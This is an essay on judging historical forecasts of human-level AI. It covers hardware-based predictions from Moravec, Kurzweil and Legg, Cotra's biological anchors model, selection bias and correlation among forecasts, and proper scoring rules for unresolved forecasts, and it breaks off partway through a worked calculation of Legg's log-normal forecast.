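Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the price of the computer needed to run a human-level program, but not the cost of training one. Moravec included that cost only implicitly, in his arrival rule, which has a robot industry paying for years of experiments and data gathering. Legg came closest to accounting for training, since he expected promising designs to get time on supercomputers, but he gave no figure for it either.

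Moravec expected human-level AI to wait for cheap machines because nobody would devote a supercomputer to imitating one person. Leaving out training also undermined this reasoning. A company can run as many copies of a trained system as it has chips for, so millions of customers share the cost of training. That made it worth spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system.

Moravec's figure does look reasonable, though, as an estimate of the computing power needed to run human-level AI. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and uses about two FLOP per parameter for each word or piece of a word it writes. At 30 pieces a second, it needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second, the same as Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. GPT-3 was well short of human-level AI and works quite differently from a brain, so the match may be a coincidence. It does show that AI became broadly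 useful at roughly the scale of computing he had in mind, rather than at a million times more or less.

### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky doubted that any estimate of the brain's computing power could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind would need at each level of knowledge. Of these, he thought only the available computing had a reliable graph. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and at some point the amount available will be enough. But nobody can predict when that will happen without knowing how much is required.

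Yudkowsky used energy to illustrate the problem with forecasting AI from computing power. A brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is meaningless. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computing power very differently, and that comparing their computing power seems better only because people know less about how the brain computes than about how it uses energy.

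The analogy is a good argument against treating the brain estimate as a threshold. An AI won't necessarily need the same number of operations as a brain, and the delays above confirm that having that many isn't enough. The analogy is a weaker argument against using computing to track progress. Training a neural network with more computing reliably improves its results, while giving a chip more watts helps only if the chip computes more. A forecaster can therefore learn something from the growth of computing even if the brain estimate isn't a threshold.

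Replying in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman described progress in AI as the product of computing, researchers' work and time. Computing had grown by many factors of ten, and the number of researchers by only a few. Like Moravec, he thought that more computing also helps researchers improve the software. He concluded that a forecast should include all three inputs but give computing the most attention. He thought Moravec's methods looked pretty good given how hard the problem is, although AI was years behind Moravec's schedule.

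Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge, because a constant number of researchers can keep discovering better algorithms. Kosoy also asked whether older methods could match modern ones if they had more computing power, for example whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 on a big enough computer. It clearly couldn't, so some progress must come from new methods.

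Mark Xu, another commenter, tried to reconcile the two views. In his account, more computing helps each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the gains shrink quickly. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well on small computers, and the new ones are better mainly because they keep improving on large computers. Most of the gains would then come from hardware, but new algorithms would be needed to get them.

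Kosoy pointed out that this account supports a forecast only if researchers find a suitable algorithm soon after each increase in computing, and if performance rises smoothly with computing even as they switch between very different algorithms. Kosoy found the second condition suspicious. If both hold, researchers should match the brain by the time they have as much computing as it uses, or earlier if evolution's algorithm was a poor one. By Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing, that time has long passed, so either at least one condition fails or the brain uses more computing than he thought.

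Christiano instead asked what works better if hardware-based forecasts don't work. He thought past forecasts of this kind had done well compared with the alternatives, but said that evidence about what other people had predicted could easily change his mind. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't compare hardware-based forecasts with the alternatives. It quotes a forecast that Yudkowsky made in 1999, but only as another mistake. That forecast gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people.

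Christiano's question doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a method can be more accurate than the alternatives and still be inaccurate. But it does affect what we can conclude from the objection. Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting precise dates for human-level AI apply to any method, including intuition, because someone relying on intuition doesn't know where the falling line is either.

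### What chess shows about hardware and software

Chess lets researchers measure the contributions of hardware and software separately, because old programs still run and chess has a common rating scale, Elo. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed testing old and new programs on both old and new hardware. Hippke, who had been running modern programs on slowed-down computers, supplied the data.

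*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* examines how well modern chess software plays at the speed of older computers. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 when limited to the speed of a 1997 personal computer. Hippke estimated that it would play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997, so better software could have beaten him on hardware people already had at home. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* covers the opposite case, which Christiano had requested.

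Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate what it would take to win the 1995 world computer chess championship, which the program Fritz won. Modern software could have won with about 50 times less computing than Fritz used. With the old software, the same amount of computing would have cost well over 1,000 times less on modern hardware. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software.

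The answer reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015. The old programs gain so little from extra computing at that level that hardware alone practically can't get them there, so the better software looks far more important. Both results come from the same data. Because hardware and software multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing for steady gains in rating. If other abilities follow the same pattern, a millionfold fall in the price of computing could produce only a modest improvement, and large growth in computing wouldn't prove that computing was the main cause of progress.

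The 2015 result seems the better guide for forecasting human-level AI. The 1995 test measures how few resources people needed to repeat something they already knew how to do, while human-level AI requires an ability that no earlier program had. Researchers working on general intelligence also lacked a sound basic method, which chess programmers had, so software probably mattered more in their field than in chess.

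### Cotra's report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the modern version of the hardware argument in 2020. Her main change was to estimate the cost of training an AI instead of the cost of running one. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require about human-level intelligence. Her model estimates the year when someone could afford to train such a system, and building it would take some time after that.

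In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied it by ten because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. A neural network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters. She then used the measured relationship between a network's size and its training needs to estimate how much computation it would take to train one that large.

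The computation needed for training depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback can take a second for someone playing a slot machine or ten years for someone starting a company. Cotra made an estimate for each of three such periods, plus three estimates that don't assume a brain-sized network. She called all six "biological anchors" because each draws on a fact about living things.

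| Anchor | Training computing, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| A human upbringing | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

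Cotra assigned a 10% probability to none of the anchors being right. The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the model depends heavily on their weights, which Cotra chose by judgement.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the middle figure of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make this affordable. The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. The model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

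The forecast date seemed fairly stable, though the changes tested partly offset one another. When *Biological Anchors* changed the weights, assumed a slower fall in computing prices and faster progress in algorithms, and cut the spending limit to a tenth, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* criticised the model for using a single value for each trend, so that uncertainty about the trends didn't widen the final range. It also predicted that Cotra's date would be too early, because computing was getting cheaper more slowly than she assumed.

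In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a panel of superforecasters made predictions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put these predictions into Cotra's model. The model then gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070, compared with about 46% by 2050 on Cotra's inputs. By 2023, new data from Epoch AI showed that some of the panel's predictions were already wrong, even though the panel made them two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

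Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and its median was 2043.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares these models with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox based on measurements from Epoch AI. The key quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing in the largest training runs adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

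In a simplified calculation, the difference in growth rates moves the forecast by about eight years. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to the middle anchor of 10³³ requires a 10¹⁰-fold increase. That takes 18 years at 3.6 times a year, ending in 2038, and just under ten years at 10.7 times a year, ending in 2030. Crox also got 2030 after putting the measured rates into Davidson's full model.

Software accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the expected and actual growth rates, on a logarithmic scale. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Her figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks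 than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

The hardware part of the argument held up better, but cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in computing. The computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. If prices halve every 2.5 years, cheaper chips contribute a factor of only about 1.3 a year. The rest came from companies spending more and training for longer. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending fairly accurately. Moravec and Kurzweil held the price of the machine fixed, so their forecasts leave out rising spending, the largest source of growth in AI computing since 2020.

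The corrected date of 2030 shouldn't count as a successful forecast, because Crox calculated it in 2025 with data that Cotra didn't have. The retrospective calls the date plausible because it matches what many people in the field now expect, but those people have seen the same data, and some of them know the model well.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also defends the choice of anchors on the grounds that the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, which leaves the average near the most plausible one. But that is a reason to use only the most plausible anchor. The average of two badly wrong figures can be right by accident, and different weights would have changed it.

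Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would arrive before Cotra's date because researchers would find a route that her model didn't include. The retrospective argues that he was right about the direction of her error but that no such change of method has occurred, since progress has come mostly from larger training runs and better versions of existing algorithms. The main exception is that since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so a model can now do better by using more computing each time it runs. The retrospective considers this change too small to explain Cotra's error. The change does weaken the distinction between training and running a model, because using more computing for either can now improve results.

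## How choosing forecasts after the fact biases the comparison

People often cite Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg because their dates fall close to the present. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) praised Moravec's view that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, and wrote that betting against him "has historically been a great way to miss the big trends". But Albanie went straight from Moravec's 1976 essay to his 1998 paper, skipping his incorrect 1978 forecast that machines would think as well as people within about ten years.

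If writers quote only the forecasts that look accurate, every quoted forecast will look accurate, whether the method behind it is good or bad. Their apparent accuracy therefore isn't evidence for the method. Judging the method requires looking at all the forecasts people made with it, including the ones nobody quotes.

A single result is weak evidence about a method, even without this kind of selection. Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of AI with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They were the leading experts and had divided the problem into sensible parts, while Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Judged by what was known at the time, the proposal deserved more trust, but Dreyfus turned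 out to be much closer to the truth.

### How many dates land close by chance

The collection of 95 dated predictions gives a rough idea of how many close dates to expect from luck. The dates up to 2100 have a standard deviation of 26 years. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2028, and count any date from 2025 to 2031 as close. The curve's height at its centre is 1 ÷ (26 × √(2π)), or about 0.0153 per year, so the expected number of close dates is:

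0.0153 × 7 × 95 ≈ 10

About ten forecasters would therefore have a date in this window even if every forecaster had drawn a year at random. If the centre of the distribution is *d* years later, the expected number is multiplied by exp(−*d*² ÷ (2 × 26²)).

| Centre of the distribution | Chance that one date falls in 2025–2031 | Expected number out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10.7% | 10.2 |
| 2040 | 9.7% | 9.2 |
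| 2050 | 7.5% | 7.1 |
| 2060 | 5.0% | 4.8 |
| 2080 | 1.5% | 1.4 |

The result doesn't depend much on the centre. Moving it 22 years later still leaves about seven close dates, more than enough to supply three famous names.

The calculation is approximate. The 26-year figure leaves out seven of Armstrong and Sotala's predictions, which were for years after 2100, and using only the other 88 lowers the first result from 10.2 to 9.5. The predicted dates also don't follow a bell curve, since many people predicted AI about twenty years from when they were writing. Nobody knows yet whether human-level AI will arrive in the window.

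Three close dates are less impressive the more forecasts they were chosen from. If someone had named three independent forecasters in advance, the chance of all three landing in the window by luck would be about 1 in 800 (0.107³). If the three were the best of twelve, the chance of at least three landing there by luck would be about 1 in 8. Twelve is an example, because nobody seems to have published a full count of hardware-based forecasts.

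Moravec's forecast may not count as one of the close ones. In the 1990s he expected machines to match people by about 2040, nine years after the window ends. Only his date for cheap hardware, or the earliest date his 1988 book can be read as giving, falls inside the window.

### Choices that move a forecaster's date

A grader has to put forecasts into a comparable form, and there is often more than one defensible way to do it. Armstrong had to make such choices for the 95 predictions because phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean either a range or a deadline. He and Sotala published the data and encouraged readers to make their own estimates.

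In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A grader could record this forecast as 2008, the midpoint of the thirty-year period, or as 2023, the deadline. Because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. A grader could also use the midpoint of that window, 2017.

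*Vernor Vinge*, a page in the online archive of AI predictions Boys Who Cried AI, lists 2023 as the predicted date and counts the forecast as wrong. That verdict is fair for Vinge's thirty-year claim but not for his window, which is still open. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) explicitly kept to the window.

The same archive, Boys Who Cried AI, treats Shane Legg less fairly. Its entry on him gives his predicted date as 2018 and lists the forecast as incorrect because that year passed without human-level AI. But in his 2011 interview, Legg gave only a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, so he thought the actual outcome was 90% likely. Someone who wanted to make Legg look accurate could instead use whichever of his mode, mean and median turns out to be closest to the actual date.

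| Forecaster | Early entry | Late entry | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, all versions | 1988 | 2040 | Whether to use the forecast from 1978 or the 1990s |
| Moravec, 1998 paper | 2020s | About 2048 | Whether the date is for hardware or for machines that match people |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2045 | Whether to use the 1999 date or the midpoint of the 1990 range |
| Vinge | 2008 | 2030 | Whether the forecast is a range or a deadline |
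| Legg | 2018 | 2028 | Whether to use the earliest plausible year, the mode or the mean |

Moravec's 1998 paper is the easiest of these to misread because its hardware date, the 2020s, is about twenty years earlier than his date for human-level AI. A grader who records the hardware date as his forecast for human-level AI makes him look more optimistic than he was, and more accurate if human-level AI arrives soon.

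Legg's forecast is hard to classify as well as to date. Al Fin (2009) responded to it in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from the month the forecast appeared. Al Fin quoted Legg's conclusion that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He criticised this as an "algorithm mindset" that made predictions of AI by 2020 or 2025 likely to fail. His objection was to Legg's view of software, not to a calculation about hardware.

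Legg's 2023 interview with Patel gives computing power and data a much larger role than his 2009 post does. An analyst could therefore classify him as hardware-based by using the interview or as intuition-based by using the post, depending on which method they wanted to win. But the post mixes the two methods, so the safest approach is to classify him as mixed, then check whether the result changes when he counts as hardware-based, counts as intuition-based, or is excluded.

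The comparison also depends on whose forecasts are set against Legg's. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading neural network researchers, once thought he was "pretty crazy" to make his prediction. In 2023 both came to expect human-level AI within five to twenty years. Their earlier reactions are a poor basis for scoring Legg against them, because neither includes a date and both are reported from Legg's memory.

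### Hardware-based forecasts that get less attention

Moravec's 1978 forecast is the clearest example of a hardware-based forecast that failed. It included an estimate of the brain's computing power, a price trend and a date that passed long ago. Another forecast he made that year, for 2010, also failed, but he based it on an analogy with evolution, so it shouldn't count against hardware extrapolation.

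Vinge's forecast is hardware-based, though less explicitly. He wrote that it rested largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, and cited Moravec's 1988 book for that trend. He gave no calculation or estimate of the brain's computing power. He also described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

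Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought AI would probably arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He was also forecasting superhuman intelligence, a broader event than human-level AI. It could come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and he thought the first three depended heavily on hardware. His thirty-year deadline has passed, but the full forecast runs until 2030.

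Bostrom's 1998 forecast combined a hardware extrapolation with a guess about neuroscience. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the minimum needed and 10¹⁷, enough to simulate every neuron separately, as the maximum. He expected supercomputers to reach the first figure between 2004 and 2008 and the second between 2015 and 2024, and AI researchers to get comparable machines up to ten years later. Both hardware dates held up, as IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005 and a supercomputer had passed the upper one by 2020.

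The software part of Bostrom's forecast was less accurate. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them, but neuroscientists did not understand them that well by then. Anyone who relied on the lower hardware figure and added no delay for software would have expected human-level AI by 2008, or by 2018 after allowing time for researchers to get access to the machines.

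Bostrom's headline date, superintelligence by 2033, is still unresolved, and it wasn't his median. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only set out the case for that date and thought the probability was below 50%. A grader who recorded 2033 as his best guess would be using too early a date.

The collection of 95 includes other hardware-based forecasts that attract little attention, such as Waltz's from 1988. Armstrong and Sotala also mention a 1994 newsgroup post by Dani Eder that compared computers with the brain's neurons and synapses.

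Some well-known failures don't belong on a list of hardware-based forecasts of human-level AI. In the 1990s the AI researcher Hugo de Garis planned to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, but failed. The human brain has nearly a hundred times as many neurons, and a target for one project isn't a forecast of human-level AI. Yudkowsky wrongly estimated 2010 but gave no argument, so nobody can tell whether he relied on hardware.

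Hardware-based forecasts have sometimes failed too. Their record looks better than the early optimists' partly because most known examples were made after 1985 and predict human-level AI in the 2020s or later, so few could have failed yet.

### Forecasts that borrow from one another

Forecasters who use the same hardware trend and the same estimate of the brain's computing power will tend to be right or wrong together. Vinge took the hardware trend from Moravec. Bostrom took the lower of his brain estimates from Moravec, along with his explanation for AI's slow progress before 1990. Legg formed his forecast after reading Kurzweil.

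Moravec's influence on Kurzweil is harder to establish. Kurzweil thanks Moravec in the acknowledgements of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for help with artificial intelligence and robotics, so the two were in contact by then. But Kurzweil had already published his date of 2029 in 1999, using his own estimate of the brain's computing power, which was much higher than Moravec's. The evidence suggests that they shared an approach and exchanged some ideas, but not that Kurzweil took his date from Moravec.

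Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts and attributed 18 of them to a small circle of futurists who had met on a few mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded regularly with people who had.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is about as informative as averaging this many independent forecasts:

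effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but any substantial correlation makes three close dates much weaker evidence than three independent successes.

Intuition-based forecasts are also correlated, because researchers read the same papers and react to the same new systems. A survey of 2,778 people therefore doesn't provide 2,778 independent judgements. If the correlation between any two answers were 0.3, the survey would be equivalent to just over three independent judgements. A large survey is still useful for finding out what researchers think, but its size doesn't remove an error that most of them share.

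Legg helped to bring about the event he was predicting, which further complicates his case. According to TIME, he took his forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 to study AI, and he later co-founded DeepMind. He told Patel that DeepMind might have sped up progress a little, but that many of the advances would have come before long anyway. If he is right, his involvement affects his score only slightly.

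### A procedure fixed in advance

Most of these problems have the same remedy, which is to settle the choices before anyone sees how they affect the result.

1. Write the inclusion rule first. A workable rule admits every forecast that survives in a text from the time and gives a year, a range or a probability for a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. Record dates for hardware alone, or for superhuman AI, separately.
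2. Search for forecasts without starting from the famous names, and read the originals. Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that the existing collection had missed, and often found that later accounts differed from the original texts.
3. Take every dated forecast by each person, but give each person the same total weight. Five versions of Moravec's forecast would count for a fifth each.
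4. Remove the names, the dates of writing and the predicted years, then have at least two coders classify the method. They should ask whether the predicted date would change if the figures for computing power changed. If it would, and little else supports the date, the forecast is hardware-based. If the text contains no such figures or trend, it is intuition-based. Anything in between is mixed.
5. Compare forecasts only within a cohort, meaning forecasts from the same period, whose authors had roughly the same information.
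6. Repeat the comparison with each forecaster left out in turn, and then with each group of connected forecasters left out.

Hiding names matters because a forecaster's reputation affects how convincing the argument seems. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. If that isn't possible, they suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking that the assessment stays the same. Hiding names won't work perfectly here, since anyone who knows the field would recognise Moravec from a calculation about the retina. Using coders from outside the field would reduce the problem.

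A second coder is necessary because even simple cases are open to dispute. Armstrong and Sotala cite Good's 1962 forecast as an example of a date based only on feelings. But in the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good also argues that the main difficulty is building a machine with a lizard's intelligence, and he gives a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The passage includes no trend in computing power, so "intuition-based" is probably still the right label, but another coder could reasonably call the forecast mixed.

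Raw agreement between coders can be misleading because some of it occurs by chance. If two coders each put half the forecasts in one class and half in another, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve. Coders who agree on 80% of forecasts would score (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which leaves enough disagreement to affect a comparison with few forecasters.

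Comparing forecasts from different periods can be misleading because the typical forecast has changed over time. AI Impacts found that public predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions, but that those from before 1980 seemed more optimistic. Most of the early optimists relied on judgement, while most hardware-based forecasts came later. Pooling all the years would make hardware extrapolation look better partly because its users had seen the early optimistic predictions fail.

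Few judgement-based forecasts survive from the 1970s and 1980s, so this rule leaves little to compare with Moravec's 1988 forecast. A grader has to use either the 1972 survey, whose respondents knew less about AI's difficulties, or surveys from 2005 onwards, whose respondents knew more. Neither comparison is ideal, so it makes sense to report both.

Leaving out one forecaster at a time shows whether the result depends on a single person, but it doesn't test other choices, such as which version of a forecast to use. Moravec's 2040, Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030 average 2033. Dropping any one of them moves the average by less than four years, but replacing Moravec's 2040 with 1988, the date he gave a decade earlier, moves it to about 2016. The choice of version can therefore matter far more than the choice of forecaster, so the procedure includes every version.

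### Would the method have worked in a slightly different history?

A forecast's date can be accurate because the method was good or because events happened to favor it. The counterfactual resiliency check, which Armstrong and colleagues applied to Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, helps to separate the two. The grader imagines a different history, changing only the parts that the model ignores, and checks whether the model would still hold. A failure shows that the model conflicts with other beliefs about history or depends on an unstated assumption, but Armstrong and colleagues don't intend the check as a way to reject models outright.

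Another example is a model by Hanson that treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to predict the next one. It does poorly on the test because a different climate could have delayed farming, and a shortage of coal in Europe could have delayed industry. Moravec's evolutionary argument for 2010 has the same weakness, because a few accidents could have changed the length of the steps it relied on.

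Armstrong and Sotala thought Moore's law depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The price trend behind Moravec's forecast was probably more fragile. It came to depend on graphics cards, and video game players paid for much of the cards' early development. With a smaller market for games, cheap chips suited to neural networks would probably have arrived later.

The arrival rule is even more fragile. Moravec and Kurzweil did not account for how much companies would spend on training. If investors had been more cautious, human-level AI would presumably take longer to arrive, but both forecasts would be the same. A ten-year delay in finding methods that improve with more computing would have had a similar effect.

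Kurzweil's date may also look good now only because computing became cheaper more slowly than he expected. He assumed that price-performance would double every year. If it had, the same money would have bought several hundred times as much computing by 2019 as it actually did, and human-level AI might well have come long before 2029. A method that depends on such an error to give a good date would fail in most cases if events had gone differently.

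The test is difficult to apply to intuition-based forecasts, because they have no stated assumptions to change. In a different history, survey respondents would also have seen different events and might have given different dates. That flexibility could be an advantage if they adjust by the right amount, but the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggests that they may react too strongly to recent events.

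## How to score a forecast whose outcome is still unknown

Without an agreed arrival date for human-level AI, a grader can only compare a single-year forecast with another forecaster's year. If the forecaster gave a full set of probabilities, the grader can calculate a score on any day, even before human-level AI arrives.

### Single dates and the break-even year

To compare two single dates, a grader takes the midpoint between them, called the break-even year:

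break-even year = (earlier date + later date) ÷ 2

The earlier date is closer if human-level AI arrives before the break-even year, and otherwise the later date is. So once that year passes without human-level AI, the comparison is settled in favor of the later date, even though the arrival date is still unknown.

| Earlier date | Later date | Break-even year | Closer date, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
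| 1985, the later reading of Simon's deadline | 2030, the end of Vinge's window | Mid-2007 | 2030 |
| 2010, Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 | 2040, Moravec's date from the 1990s | 2025 | 2040 |
| 2029, Kurzweil | 2040, Moravec | Mid-2034 | Open |
| 2029, Kurzweil | 2060, the 2022 survey of researchers | Mid-2044 | Open |

The closer of two forecasts can still be far off. If human-level AI arrives in 2090, a forecast of 2030 will be closer than a forecast of 1985, but still 60 years too early. When a forecast date has passed without human-level AI, a grader can also give a minimum error, which grows every year. The 1985 forecast is already at least 41 years too early.

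This method treats every date as the same kind of answer, although some forecasters may have given a mean and others a median or a mode. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) showed that this can be badly misleading. He simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile price by three imaginary forecasters. One knew the process that generated the prices and reported the mean it implied. The other two each repeated a fixed number every day, one far too high and the other far too low. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error, but the one who always gave the low number had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with the informed forecaster's 0.97.

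The informed forecaster lost because the mean is the best answer only under squared error, while the median is best under absolute error. Gneiting concluded that graders should either tell forecasters the scoring method in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the median. Nobody did either for Moravec, Kurzweil or Legg.

A forecast that gives only the mode, the single most likely year, is harder still to score. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) lists the mode among the quantities for which no scoring method reliably gives the honest answer the best score. Legg's 2025 was a mode, so scoring that year by itself would be unfair to him.

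With only one event to predict, squared and absolute error agree on which of two dates is closer, but they can disagree on which group of forecasters is more accurate. If two forecasters in one group are each 10 years off, and two in another are 0 and 18 years off, the second group has the lower average absolute error but the higher average squared error. Researchers comparing hardware-based and intuition-based forecasters therefore need to choose between the two measures before they start scoring.

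### Windows

Some forecasters gave a range of years. If they attached a probability to it, a grader can use the Winkler score, which adds the width of the window to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × years outside the window

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigned to dates outside the window, and lower scores are better. A wider window raises the score even when it contains the event, so a forecaster can't score well just by making the window very wide. For a 90% window, α is 0.1, and each year by which the event misses the window adds as much to the score as 20 years of extra width.

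Brehmer and Gneiting found that whether a window can be scored fairly depends on how the forecaster chose it. The Winkler score works for a window that leaves equal probability on each side. If every forecaster has to name a window of the same length, a grader can fairly score each one by whether it contains the event. But they proved that in most practical settings, no fair score exists for the shortest window that holds a given share of the probability, such as 90%.

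Vinge gave no probability for his window of 2005 to 2030. A grader can record that the predicted event didn't happen before 2005, but can't yscore the upper limit until the event happens or 2030 passes. Good's 1959 range of roughly 1972 to 1989 has already missed by about 37 years. But a grader has no principled way to weigh Good's miss against Vinge's wide window without knowing how sure each forecaster was.

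The confidence level we assume affects how Vinge's window compares with McCarthy's range of 1982 to 2477. McCarthy's range is 495 years wide and Vinge's is 25. If both men meant 90%, McCarthy's range would score better if human-level AI arrived after mid-2053, more than 23.5 years past the end of Vinge's window. If both meant two chances in three, the penalty falls to 6 per year outside the range, and McCarthy's range would score better only after 2108. The texts give no reason to prefer either reading.

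### Full probability distributions

A forecast that gives a probability for every year can be scored at any time with a method from medical statistics. When a drug trial ends, some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients lived past a certain date. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The arrival date of human-level AI is also right-censored in December 2026, because we know only that it falls later.

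Let F(c) be the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the observation date c. While the event has not happened, the score is:

ln(1 − F(c))

While the outcome is unknown, a forecast's score is the natural logarithm of its survival probability, the chance the forecaster gave to human-level AI not arriving by now. A forecaster who put that chance at 80% scores −0.22, and one who put it at 20% scores −1.61. Scores closer to zero are better.

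Once the event happens, at time T, the score becomes:

ln f(T)

Here f(T) is the probability density at T, or roughly the probability the forecaster gave to the year around T. The forecaster now gets credit for concentrating probability near the right date, not just for expecting a long enough wait.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas from the idea that a grader should first reduce the forecast to what an observer could have seen by the observation date, and then score it. The grader combines every year after 2026 into a single outcome, "not yet", and adds together the forecaster's probabilities for those years. The paper reverses the signs of the formulas, so lower scores are better.

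The method is fair in that no forecast can score better, on average, than the true probabilities, so forecasters gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs. Rindt, Hu and colleagues proved this in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021). *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) also proves it for a grader who sees only the censored data.

Some popular alternatives fail this test. Rindt and colleagues examined one, the survival-CRPS, which measures the gap between the forecast curve and the outcome. When the observation date is fixed, a forecaster can improve this score by claiming that the event is certain to have happened by then, even when that isn't certain. In one example, a false forecast scored 1.646 and the true one 3.884, where lower is better. The log score ranked the two correctly.

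A score can also be unreliable if it fills in the missing arrival date from the forecast being graded, for example by using Legg's own probabilities to estimate how far off he will be. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores of this kind and found that they sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

The proofs assume that the observation date is independent of when the event happens. A date fixed years ago would meet that condition, but choosing to score AI forecasts in 2026 because AI seems close to human level would partly violate it. The proofs also concern averages over many events, and human-level AI can arrive only once. The scores are best read as a measure of how much the evidence so far favours one forecast over another.

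### Legg's forecast worked through

Legg is the only one of the three main forecasters who stated enough for this method. He described his forecast as log-normal, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. Legg didn't give a starting point for the wait, so the calculation has to assume one. Counting from the start of 2010, just after his blog post, the mode is 15 years and the mean 18:

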